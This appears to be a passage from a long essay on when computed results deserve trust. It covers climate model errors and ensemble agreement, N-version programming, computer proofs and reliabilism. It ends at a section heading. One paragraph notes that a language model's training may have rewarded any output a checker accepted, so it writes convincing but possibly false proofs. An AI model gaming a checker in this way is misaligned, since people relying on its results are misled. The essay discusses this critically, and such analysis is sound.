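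Rainfall is even harder to simulate, because much of it falls from clouds smaller than a grid cell. A 2019 review by Veronika Eyring and colleagues lists errors that many models share, including a second band of heavy rain in the tropical Pacific south of the equator, which observations don't show, and an Amazon that is too dry. In 2024, Isla Simpson and colleagues reported an error in a trend that matters for forecasts of drought and fire. In the models, the air over dry regions has become moister since 1980 as it warmed, but measurements show almost no increase in moisture.

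The year 2023 set a heat record at almost 1.5 °C above the late 19th century, and 2024 was warmer still. Helge Goessling and colleagues estimated in *Science* that the usual causes, such as greenhouse gases and El Niño, could not explain about 0.2 °C of the heat in 2023. They found that the Earth had reflected a record low share of sunlight that year, largely because it had fewer low clouds. Cleaner ship fuel may have contributed, since sulfur from ships brightens clouds. If the warming itself reduced the clouds, many models underestimate future warming.

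Jens Terhaar and colleagues reached a less alarming conclusion in *Nature* in 2025. They estimated that a jump in sea surface temperature as large as the one observed should happen about once in 500 years at the present rate of warming. But when they searched 270 runs of climate models, they found similar jumps, after which temperatures returned to the long-term trend. On that account, the jump was a rare event that the models allow for, though a single event can't show whether the cause was chance or a process missing from the models. The energy balance raises more doubt about the models because it concerns a trend over two decades. Satellites show that the Earth has been gaining heat faster and faster since the early 2000s, and most models have difficulty reproducing so large an increase.

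These results don't cancel the earlier ones if models are judged by their adequacy for a particular purpose. Together, the results justify some trust in the models on the Earth's average temperature over several decades, but much less on the rainfall of a particular region or the temperature of a particular ocean.

### Forecasting a climate that nobody has observed

By 2100 the air may hold more carbon dioxide than at any time in millions of years. No thermometer record covers such conditions, so forecasts have to go beyond the range in which the models have been closely tested. The groundwater models failed when they went much less far beyond their tested range.

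Physical laws make this more reasonable than it sounds. Consider how much water vapor the air can hold. The pressure of the vapor in saturated air is 12.3 hectopascals at 10 °C and 23.4 at 20 °C. Someone who knew only these two values might draw a straight line through them:

| Temperature | Straight line | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 17.8 | 17.0 | 5 percent too high |
| 30 °C | 34.5 | 42.4 | 19 percent too low |
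| 40 °C | 45.6 | 73.8 | 38 percent too low |

The line works well between the two known points, so a test there would not reveal its error at 40 °C. The thermodynamic law for vapor pressure is nearly right at every temperature in the table. People have reason to trust it outside the range of the weather records because it follows from the conservation of energy and other principles that physicists have tested in many other settings. They have the same reason to trust the other established physics in the models.

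Present-day observations also help test models of a warmer world, because that world would largely consist of conditions that already exist somewhere. If Paris warms by 4 °C, its summers will have the kind of heat that models already simulate for southern Spain.

Neither argument covers the whole model. The cloud formulas are more like a straight line fitted to data than a physical law, because modelers fitted them partly to the present climate. This is why models agree much better on the direction of the warming than on its size, and why the ice-age test of CESM was valuable.

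### Models that learn from weather records

Some newer models have almost no built-in physics. GraphCast, presented by Google DeepMind in 2023, is a neural network trained on about 40 years of global weather data to predict the weather six hours ahead. It repeats this step to forecast ten days ahead. It did better than the leading conventional model on most measures and needed far less computing.

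When a machine-learned model forecasts tomorrow's weather in today's climate, the conditions are close to its training data. In 2024, Thomas Rackow and colleagues gave GraphCast and two similar models weather from two simulated climates, one preindustrial and one 2.9 °C warmer than today. The models' forecasts for the next few days were still skillful. But two of the three models drifted toward colder temperatures in the warm climate, and two drifted toward warmer ones in the preindustrial climate. In both cases the drift was toward the climate of the training data, an error that is small after a week but would ruin a century-long simulation.

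Training on several climates helps but has limits. Spencer Clark and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a network on runs of a conventional model with different amounts of carbon dioxide. The network correctly reproduced the climate for an amount that was missing from the training data. But when they suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the simulated atmosphere changed to its new state far too quickly and gained heat that had no source. Models built on the conservation of energy are designed to prevent this error.

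NeuralGCM, a model from Google Research, calculates the large movements of the air from the equations of physics and uses a neural network for clouds and other small processes. Its developers reported in 2024 that it could simulate decades of present climate but did not extrapolate to substantially different ones. The physics equations were not enough to make up for the network's lack of training on such climates.

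Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all strong hurricanes and typhoons from the training data of a weather network, then tested it on some of the strongest on record. It consistently predicted storms that were too weak. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, the network could forecast them there with some skill because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. This gives some reason to trust such networks for a warmer Paris, which would resemble places already in the data, but less reason to trust them for conditions that occur nowhere on Earth today.

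## Agreement between independently built programs and models

Climate scientists usually run dozens of models from different centers and trust a result more when the models agree. Mathematicians likewise trust the four-color theorem more because separately written programs gave the same answer. But agreement is good evidence only if the programs or models are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

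Suppose two programs each give the wrong answer to one yes-or-no question in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on about one question in 10,000, so an answer they agree on is very reliable. If half of each program's errors come from a mistake they share, both are wrong on about one question in 200, so running the second program only halves the risk of accepting a wrong answer.

### An average keeps the errors that the results share

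A short formula describes the same effect for numerical results. Suppose N results each have an error with variance s², and the errors of any two results have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance rs² and a separate part with variance (1 − r)s². Averaging divides the variance of the separate parts by N, because they partly cancel, but it leaves the shared part as it was. The variance of the average is therefore

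$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right).$$

With 30 results and a correlation of 0.3, the expression in brackets is 0.3 + 0.7/30, or about 0.323. An average of n unrelated results would have variance s²/n, so these 30 results are worth only 1/0.323, or about three, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps:

| Number of results | Worth in independent results, if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
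| 30 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |

We can't detect this problem from the results alone, because a shared error shifts them all by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged. If each of the 30 results is typically off by 1 °C, they will scatter by about 0.84 °C around their average. Someone who assumed they were independent would divide 0.84 °C by √30 and conclude that the average is off by about 0.15 °C. The true figure is 0.57 °C, almost four times as much.

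### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Some engineers rely on agreement between programs to keep people safe. In N-version programming, several programmers or teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. The Airbus A310 had two programs to control its wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Reliability estimates for such systems often assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

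Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check 15 conditions, such as whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

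Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Three or more failed together in 704 cases, when fewer than one such case was expected in the whole experiment. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

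Their counts also show what a vote among three programs would have achieved, if the vote fails whenever at least two of the three do:

| | Average failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| One program | 702 |
| Vote of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |
| Vote of three, as observed | about 37 |

Voting made failures about 19 times rarer, compared with the more than 600 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

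Some of the shared faults were easy to understand. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The angle is 0° if that point is at one end and 180° if it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same mistakes from the same teachers.

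Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other, because some inputs are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked out the theory in 1985. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each program has a 50 percent chance of failing on it but never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 2,000. Two programs will fail together on one input in 4,000, far more often than the one in four million that multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

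### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and inadequate testing, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs went into use. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

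Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong when programs fail together. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson analyzed the faults behind these joint failures in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). The Los Angeles group had not reported how often its programs failed together, so its results could not contradict the earlier ones. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

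Knight and Leveson seem to have the stronger case. According to their reply, a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. One of the critics had taken part in that study. The critics were right that students' programs of a few hundred lines may not represent industrial software. But nobody had shown that professionals make more varied mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the 1986 experiment shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for the one problem they tested.

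Testing can't show that the most critical systems are reliable enough. US regulators want failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Testing two programs to a much lower standard and multiplying their failure rates works only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli say in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

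Cost used to limit N-version programming. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models can write many versions cheaply. Versions written by the same model may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Even programmers who work independently would all repeat an error in the specification. Knight and Leveson describe one remedy, in which two people write specifications separately and compare them before anyone starts programming. This works only if the two writers think independently. In another experiment, one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language, so a misunderstanding of the task could easily have ended up in all of them.

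### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate centers run the same experiments on their models and share the results through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Its fifth phase, CMIP5, supplied simulations for the 2013 IPCC report, and CMIP6 supplied them for the 2021 report. The models come from many countries, but centers copy code from each other and build new models from old ones.

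Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, measured how closely climate models' simulated patterns of temperature or rainfall resembled each other and grouped the most similar models into a family tree. Models from the same center ended up close together, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, reported that the new models matched observations better than the old models but were not independent of the old models or of one another.

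Centers have good reason to share code, because a well-tested ocean component is usually better than one a small team writes from scratch. But sharing can improve every model and still make their average worse. Suppose ten models each have an error variance of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.1. The error variance of their average is then 0.19. If they all adopt a better component that halves each model's error variance but raises the correlation to 0.5, the error variance of the average rises to 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 0.275.

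Climate models that share no code may still have the same errors, because their developers read the same papers and face the same limits on computing power. Those limits force nearly all developers to use simplified formulas for clouds.

### Parker and Lloyd on what agreement supports

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Parker asks whether agreement among climate models makes a prediction more credible, and considers several arguments that it does. A unanimous answer would have to be right if the ensemble were certain to include at least one model good enough to settle the question, but an ensemble contains whatever models research centers have built, and nobody can show that one of them is good enough. Nobody can treat the models as a random sample of all plausible models either, because no one knows what the full range looks like.

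Another argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If 25 jurors judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 85 percent of the time. But climate models are not independent, and nobody knows how likely each one is to be right about the future. Parker concludes that none of these arguments justifies significantly more confidence in a prediction about future climate. The prediction can still be well supported, but the support has to come from something other than the models' agreement.

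Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends a different use of agreement. She considers models that share a "causal core", here the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit radiation, but represent clouds, ocean mixing and other processes differently. She argues that agreement among these models supports the core if the models match past observations and there is separate evidence for the core and for the varying parts. John Tyndall's 19th-century laboratory experiments supported the core, and measurements support many of the cloud formulas.

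Her main example comes from the IPCC's 2007 report. Fourteen models with both human and natural influences reproduced the 20th century's warming of about 0.8 °C quite well in 58 runs. Five models with only natural influences, such as volcanoes, produced too little warming in 19 runs. Changing the cloud formula did not remove the warming, but leaving out the human influences did. This is good evidence that greenhouse gases caused much of the warming, especially since the pattern at different heights also fits.

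The models' agreement on past warming is much weaker evidence about how strongly the climate responds to forcing. In 2007 Jeffrey Kiehl, a climate scientist whom Lloyd quotes, found that the models' total man-made forcing differed by a factor of two and that the more sensitive models tended to have less forcing. Most of the difference came from airborne particles, which cool the Earth by an uncertain amount. A model with twice the sensitivity of another and half its forcing produces about the same past warming. Models that agree on 20th-century warming could therefore still differ widely in their projections for the 21st century.

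Parker and Lloyd disagree less than they seem to. Parker asks whether agreement alone supports a prediction, while Lloyd asks whether agreement, together with other evidence, supports an explanation of the past. If the explanation is right, predictions based on it also become more credible, but because of the physics rather than the number of models that agree.

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier argues that critics blame the models too much. Suppose every model puts the climate sensitivity between 2.1 and 4.4 °C. As long as each model does better than chance and they are not too similar, their agreement should raise confidence that the true value lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C rather than outside that range. But the agreement gives no reason to prefer that range to one from 2 to 5 °C, because every model's value lies in both. Most open questions in climate science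 are like this second comparison, since scientists already know that more carbon dioxide warms the Earth and want to know by how much.

His point also explains why a near-copy of a model adds little evidence. An exact copy of a model that scientists have already run is certain to agree with it, whether or not the result is true. A similar model adds some evidence, though perhaps not much.

### The CMIP6 models that warm too much

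CMIP6 showed how giving every model equal weight can distort an average. In 2020 Mark Zelinka and colleagues compared 27 of the new models and found climate sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, with ten models above 4.5 °C. NCAR's CESM2, which simulated the last ice age as far too cold, was among the most sensitive. The main cause of the high sensitivities was that low clouds outside the tropics shrank more, or thickened less, as the simulated Earth warmed. Kuma et al. (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, add that CMIP6 contained more runs from variants of the same model than CMIP5 did, which also distorts a simple average.

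The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, published in 2021, used other evidence to estimate climate sensitivity, including past climates, measured warming and the physics of clouds. Its best estimate was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. It was also the first IPCC report to use observations to constrain its main projections of global temperature. Earlier reports had relied mostly on the range of the models' results.

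Models that simulate too much warming in recent decades also tend to project more future warming, and one kind of constraint uses this relationship. For example, three models might simulate past warming of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 °C per decade and project a further 3.0, 3.8 and 4.6 °C by 2100. Their unweighted average is 3.8 °C of further warming. If the Earth actually warmed by 0.20 °C per decade, the relationship suggests 3.0 °C instead.

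This is sensible, but it can fail if something unusual, such as the recent cooling of the eastern Pacific, has held down the observed warming. The IPCC therefore combined several such constraints with a simple model adjusted to match its separate estimate of climate sensitivity. For the highest-emissions scenario, it projected that the end of the century would be 3.3 to 5.7 °C warmer than the late 19th century, with a best estimate of 4.4 °C.

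Hausfather and several other climate scientists warned in *Nature* in 2022 that many researchers were still averaging all the CMIP6 models. They recommended either leaving out models with an implausible response or studying what happens at a given amount of warming instead of in a given year. A model that reaches 2 °C too early may still be useful for estimating how rainfall changes at that level of warming.

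John Dunne and colleagues described the plans for CMIP7 in 2025. The standard simulations of the past now run to 2021 instead of 2014, adding seven years to compare with observations. The core experiments also include runs that measure a model's forcing separately, which makes it easier to notice when a high sensitivity and a weak forcing cancel out. More simulations start from emissions of carbon dioxide and calculate how much stays in the air, so errors in simulated forests and oceans can now affect the simulated warming too. Soon after modeling centers submit their results, new shared software compares them with observations.

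These changes should help scientists spot an overly sensitive model sooner, but they don't make the models more independent. Any center that runs the core experiments can still take part, even if its model is closely related to one already in the ensemble.

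## Whether an unsurveyed computation can give knowledge

Second programs, proof checkers and measurements all give people reasons to believe a computed result. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who believes a result for these reasons knows it, and about whether a theorem believed this way counts as mathematical knowledge of the usual kind.

### Tymoczko's argument

Knowledge is a priori if its justification does not rest on observation, and empirical if it does. A person can work out a priori that 7 + 5 = 12, but has to look outside to learn whether it is raining. Philosophers have traditionally treated all of mathematics as a priori. In 1979 Tymoczko argued that the four-color theorem was the first exception:

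1. A mathematical proof has to be surveyable.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four-color proof.
3. Mathematicians fill this gap by running a program and trusting the output. This amounts to an experiment, because their trust rests on evidence about how reliable computers are.
4. People therefore know the four-color theorem empirically.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. Simon gives many proofs that his colleagues can follow, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to read. His colleagues trust him so much that "Simon says" becomes an accepted way to justify a theorem. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. The difference is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable, though it is the kind that engineers and physicists collect.

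Secco and Pereira list four common beliefs that Tymoczko thought people would have to give up or modify: that people know every theorem a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science. The last belief is independent of the others. The philosopher Dag Prawitz agreed that people know the four-color theorem only empirically, but he held that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's. Some of the first people to hear about the proof also trusted the computer more. Appel recalled an early talk where people under 40 could not believe that 700 pages of hand calculations were correct, while those over 40 had the same doubt about a proof by computer.

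### Where the critics disagree with him

Paul Teller denied that a proof has to be surveyable. In his view, surveying is only how people find out whether something is a proof. If a good mathematician writes a proof that Teller can't follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Womack (1993), in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, defends the same distinction between being a proof and being recognizable as one.

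This seems right about the word "proof", but it barely weakens Tymoczko's conclusion. A flawless proof locked in a safe is still a proof, but nobody can learn the theorem from it without some reason to think the safe contains one. For the four-color theorem, that reason was still the computer's reliability.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted Tymoczko's point that the four-color theorem rests partly on empirical evidence, but denied that this was new. Anyone who relies on a calculation has to believe that the method is sound, that the instructions express it correctly, that the person or machine followed them, and that the reported result is the one the calculation produced. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 on paper relies on all of this too, trusting that she copied the digits correctly and remembered to carry. If this makes a result empirical, then a lot of mathematics was empirical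 long before the theorem was proved by computer in 1976.

Tyler Burge argued that a person can rely on a source without adding empirical evidence to her justification. Someone who reads page ten of a proof relies on her memory of page one. Her memory must work for her to follow the proof, but she does not use facts about it as premises. Burge held that memory only preserves the justification she already had. He thought that other people's statements can pass on a justification similarly, because we are entitled to accept what we understand unless we have stronger reasons not to. In 1998 he extended this argument to computers, arguing that a mathematician could know a theorem a priori from a program's output.

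Tymoczko had already described a hard case for this view, in which a supercomputer reports a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, with a proof too long for anyone to understand. Most people would suspect the computer before they gave up arithmetic. Burge can answer that they have strong reasons for doubt in this case. But anyone who knows how common bugs are has some reason to doubt every long computation, and people deal with that doubt by testing the program or writing another one. Burge could still say that the tests only remove a doubt and are not part of the justification. That distinction makes little difference to someone deciding whether to trust a result, because she needs the tests either way.

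Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord argued in 2007 that people who worry about computer proofs confuse searching for a proof with checking one. The search may use large programs written for a single problem. If it ends in a formal proof, one small, fixed checker can confirm the result, and bugs in the search programs no longer matter. A person with unlimited time and paper could do the checker's work just by following its rules. Arkoudas and Bringsjord concluded that the justification is not fundamentally different from the one a surveyable proof gives, and that it can be a priori.

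Arkoudas and Bringsjord's argument defends Gonthier's formal proof better than it defends Appel and Haken's, because no computer had printed out the complete 1976 proof for a checker to read. Nobody has unlimited time and paper, so people still have to trust one run of one checker on a real machine. The bugs found in Lean's kernel in July 2026 show that this trust can be misplaced. But Arkoudas and Bringsjord do show that people need to trust far less than Tymoczko thought.

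Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, gives another reason not to call these computations experiments. When he wrote, extensive calculations suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Such calculations check some of infinitely many cases, while the four-color programs check every configuration on a finite list, so the four-color theorem is not a generalization from samples. Tymoczko's claim, however, was about people's grounds for believing that the programs checked the whole list. Paulson grants that people have to take the longest proofs partly on faith.

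### Proofs as messages

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis ask what makes mathematicians believe a theorem in practice. They cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and say that only a tiny fraction gain wide acceptance. In their account, a proof is a message that a mathematician explains to colleagues, circulates as a draft and sends to referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs. If it survives this process, mathematicians come to regard the theorem as established.

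On this view, a single proof adds surprisingly little confidence in a result. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and each group had good reason to look for a mistake in the other's, but neither could find one. The evidence favored the Americans only when a third group reached their result with another proof.

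De Millo and his coauthors used this account to attack program verification, which tries to prove formally that a program meets its specification. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". They argued that people could believe such a proof only blindly, because nobody would read it, tell a friend about it or borrow an idea from it, and they predicted that verification was "bound to fail".

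That prediction has not held up. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported that a tool for testing compilers with random programs had found more than 325 previously unknown bugs in widely used compilers. They also spent about six processor-years testing CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness for most of its parts. They found a few errors in the parts the proof did not cover, but none of the kind they had found in the corresponding parts of every other compiler they tested. Few people have read the proof, but it evidently made the compiler more reliable. The random tests did not rely on the proof, so they gave independent evidence of this.

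The social process that the 1979 paper describes is also not very good at catching errors. Kempe's readers took eleven years to find his mistake, and the gap in the classification of the finite simple groups lasted about twenty years.

However, the paper was right about specifications. People start from an informal idea of what a program should do, so somebody has to translate that idea into a formal statement, and no formal proof can cover that step. The paper adds that a verification is worth something only if people wrote the program and the specification independently. In practice, they tend to change one to fit the other whenever a test fails. Specifications can also be very long, as with the payroll of the French national railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

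Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when Harry Lewis was putting the paper into a collection of classics, a colleague of his accused it of polemical overreach. The charge fits the prediction better than the rest of the paper. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proofs and programs develop socially but see no conflict with formal verification. This matches what happened with Lean, where hardly anybody reads the long proofs but many people read the definitions, use the library and repair the checkers.

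Using a theorem can expose an error even if nobody has read the proof, since a false theorem may sooner or later lead to a contradiction. But this check works only for theorems that people build on. Mathematicians have little use for the fact that the coloring fails at 7,825, but according to Paulson, the absence of a projective plane of order ten has major implications for combinatorics.

### Evidence that a reader cannot take over

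Don Fallis asked in 1997 why mathematicians reject proofs that leave a tiny, known chance of error, when the chance of a mistake in a long ordinary proof is often larger. Kenny Easwaran answered in 2009 that the rejected proofs are not transferable. A proof is transferable if an expert can be convinced by its steps alone, without trusting the author.

The standard example is a test for prime numbers by Michael Rabin, which De Millo and colleagues also discuss. It uses the fact that if p is an odd prime and a is any whole number from 1 to p − 1, then dividing

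$$a^{(p-1)/2}$$

by p leaves a remainder of either 1 or p − 1. Any other remainder proves that p is not prime. Take p = 91, so that the exponent is 45. Dividing $2^{45}$ by 91 leaves 57, so 91 is not prime. (It is 7 × 13.) But dividing $10^{45}$ by 91 leaves 90, just as if 91 were prime. Of the 90 possible choices of a, 18 are misleading in this way.

Rabin's full test is slightly more complicated for some numbers, though not for 91. He proved that if a number is not prime, at most a quarter of the choices are misleading. Such a number will therefore pass all of 20 random choices less than once in a trillion times.

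Suppose a mathematician sends a colleague the choices 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 22, 29, 38, 53 and 62, and says that 91 passed the test with all ten, so it is almost certainly prime. Her colleague can repeat the ten calculations and will find no mistake. If she had drawn the numbers at random, this would be strong evidence, because 91 would pass ten random tests only about once in ten million times. In fact she picked these numbers because 91 passes with them although it is not prime. The calculations don't show how she chose the numbers, so her colleague has to take her word for it.

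A result that a number is not prime, by contrast, is transferable. Chance is a problem only when the proof itself relies on it, not when it helps someone find the proof. Anyone who checks that $2^{45}$ leaves a remainder of 57 when divided by 91 can be sure that 91 is not prime, even if the person who suggested 2 found it by luck.

The colleague can also draw his own random numbers and run the test again, which gives him evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the sender. Publishing the code of a computer proof helps in the same way, since a reader who can't follow the steps can at least run them. In many cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, a scrambling function computes the test points from the proof itself, so the prover can't simply pick convenient ones. Aaronson, in *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, notes that these newer kinds of proof play a role in cryptography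 but not in mathematical research.

Easwaran's requirement concerns what mathematicians should accept from each other, and it doesn't settle what one person can know. Someone who honestly runs Rabin's test 20 times has excellent grounds for believing the result, even though she can't give anyone else those grounds in writing.

### Computational reliabilism

Readers can take over much less from a climate simulation, because even a full list of its steps would not show that its result is true of the Earth. Durán and Formanek therefore drop the requirement that people survey the process. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, but when a good machine makes one, the next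 will probably be good too.

Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. It says that a person is justified in believing the result of a simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. Goldman did not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect scientists to give reasons for thinking so, and they name four sources of such reasons:

| Source | What people do | How it can mislead |
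|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | check that the code solves the equations and compare its output with measurements | measurements may be scarce |
| Robustness analysis | see whether differently built models give the same result | the models may share an error |
| History of successes and failures | reuse methods that have worked before | a method may fail in a new field |
| Expert knowledge | ask specialists to judge the assumptions and the results | specialists can be biased |

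They consider verification and validation stronger than expert knowledge, but they offer no way to measure how much each source adds.

Durán and Formanek's example of robustness is a pair of epidemic simulations for Italy. One represented every person separately, and the other divided the country into areas in which everybody mixed evenly. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but 5 to 10 percent more of the population was infected in the simpler one because of its even mixing. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers are justified in believing the result about timing. This conclusion is too quick, because both simulations started from exactly the same conditions, and an error in those could have shifted both peaks together. Comparing the dates with a real epidemic would have been a better test.

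They also say that in climate science expert knowledge matters more than validation, because data are scarce. This is fair for projections for 2100, but they overlook how much scientists have learned from volcanic eruptions, past climates and old forecasts. Experts also tend to accept results that fall within the range they expect, and that habit can't expose an error in their expectations.

### Which process, and who keeps the score

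In 1998 Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed an objection to reliabilism called the generality problem. Every process belongs to many classes, and some of these classes are more reliable than others. For example, Hansen's 1988 projection for Scenario B is one of the 17 climate projections that Hausfather and his coauthors tested. After they allowed for forcing, 14 of the 17 (82 percent) agreed with observations. The Scenario B projection is also one of three from the same program, of which two (67 percent) agreed. Reliabilism has no rule for choosing which of these figures measures the reliability of the process.

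Naming a purpose helps, as when people judge models by their adequacy for purpose, because CESM2 could be reliable for one use and unreliable for another. But a narrower class of simulations contains fewer past cases. No simulation has yet been shown to correctly predict the climate of a world with twice the preindustrial carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide has not reached that level.

Another objection is that people can measure a success rate only if they have some other way to find out the truth. Jonathan Vogel illustrated this in 2000 with a driver who never checks her fuel gauge against anything else. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After a month she has a perfect record and decides that the gauge is reliable. Even if it is, her record is no evidence of that, because a broken gauge would have produced the same record.

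Durán and Formanek see part of this problem. A simulation that starts from random numbers is only as good as the program that generates them, so people need reasons to trust that program, and then reasons to trust those reasons. They admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán has since moved his emphasis from success rates to what he calls reliability indicators. In 2021 he and Karin Jongsma argued that doctors can be justified in believing the output of an opaque medical algorithm if such indicators support it. They added that justified belief alone does not justify acting on the output, because ethical questions remain. In a later chapter, *Beyond transparency*, he extended the theory to machine learning, counting an algorithm as reliable if people applied reliability indicators when they specified, coded, used and maintained it. The indicators include formal methods,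 performance scores, the skills of experts and the customs of a research field.

This is a reasonable answer to the generality problem, since people can look at how a particular algorithm came about instead of choosing a class for it. It is less convincing as an answer to Vogel, because someone has to show that algorithms with good indicators give true results more often than algorithms without them. This again requires cases in which people learned the truth in some other way. Performance scores usually come from such cases, but research customs may not.

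### Trusting experts, and trusting AI systems

People depended on others for knowledge long before they depended on computers. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. No single author could have gathered all the evidence or had the expertise to judge every part of it. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things for which others hold the evidence, or no individual knows the result. In 1991 he added that trust in experts depends on their character. They have to be honest, competent and careful, and know the limits of their competence.

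The same is true of mathematics. In *4CT vs FLT*, Cook (1998) says that probably no single mathematician has checked the whole classification of the finite simple groups, and asks whether its proof is more convincing than the computer proof of the four-color theorem. The classification proof had a gap that went unrepaired for a long time, which came from misplaced trust, not from dishonesty.

Hardwig's grounds for trust do not fit AI systems well. A mathematician who knowingly publishes a false proof risks her career, whereas a language model faces no such penalty, and its training may have rewarded any output that a checker accepted. Burge's default of trusting intelligible claims also looks weak for language models, because they write fluent, intelligible proofs whether or not the proofs are correct.

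Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey (2024) agree with Burge that Appel and Haken could gain a priori knowledge from their program, because it automated steps of human mathematical reasoning. They deny that people can gain such knowledge directly from a large language model, which is opaque in a different way. But they think a model combined with a proof checker that automates human checking can give a priori knowledge, even when nobody can survey the proof.

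This fits how mathematicians treated the Riemann proof in November 2026, when they relied on the checkers and on a statement that experts had vetted, not on the prover's record. It also explains why they were slower to accept OpenAI's written argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, which no one had run through a checker. The danger is that people stop asking what the checker covers. Andrew Granville's *Accepted proofs* (2023) warns of growing myths about the correctness of computer proofs.

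### A check that does not depend on the computation

Vogel's driver could test her gauge by filling the tank at a gas station and checking the dial, because the pump's reading does not depend on the gauge. Several of the other positions also call for an independent check. De Millo and colleagues judge a program for synthesizing chemicals by whether it synthesizes them, and think no proof of its correctness could improve on that standard. Easwaran wants a reader to be able to reach the conclusion without relying on the author's word. Durán's indicators need results that people can compare with known answers.

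Burge and Goldman do not require the believer to have made any such check, and they may well be right about what knowledge requires. A driver with a good fuel gauge plausibly knows that her tank is full, even if she has never thought about gauges. But their theories don't help her find out whether her gauge is good, and people face the same question about a new computation whenever they have to decide whether to accept it.

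Whether a check is independent also depends on the error it is supposed to catch. A second program that also uses the treasurer's column C could catch a bug in her code, but it would not catch a mistake in her choice of column.

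## Computed values: what repetition, certificates and formal proof could establish

Nobody has yet computed what people would value after idealized reflection. But philosophers and AI researchers have described fairly precisely what a machine might compute, so we can already ask what a second program, a certificate or a formal proof could show about the result.

### What the machine would compute

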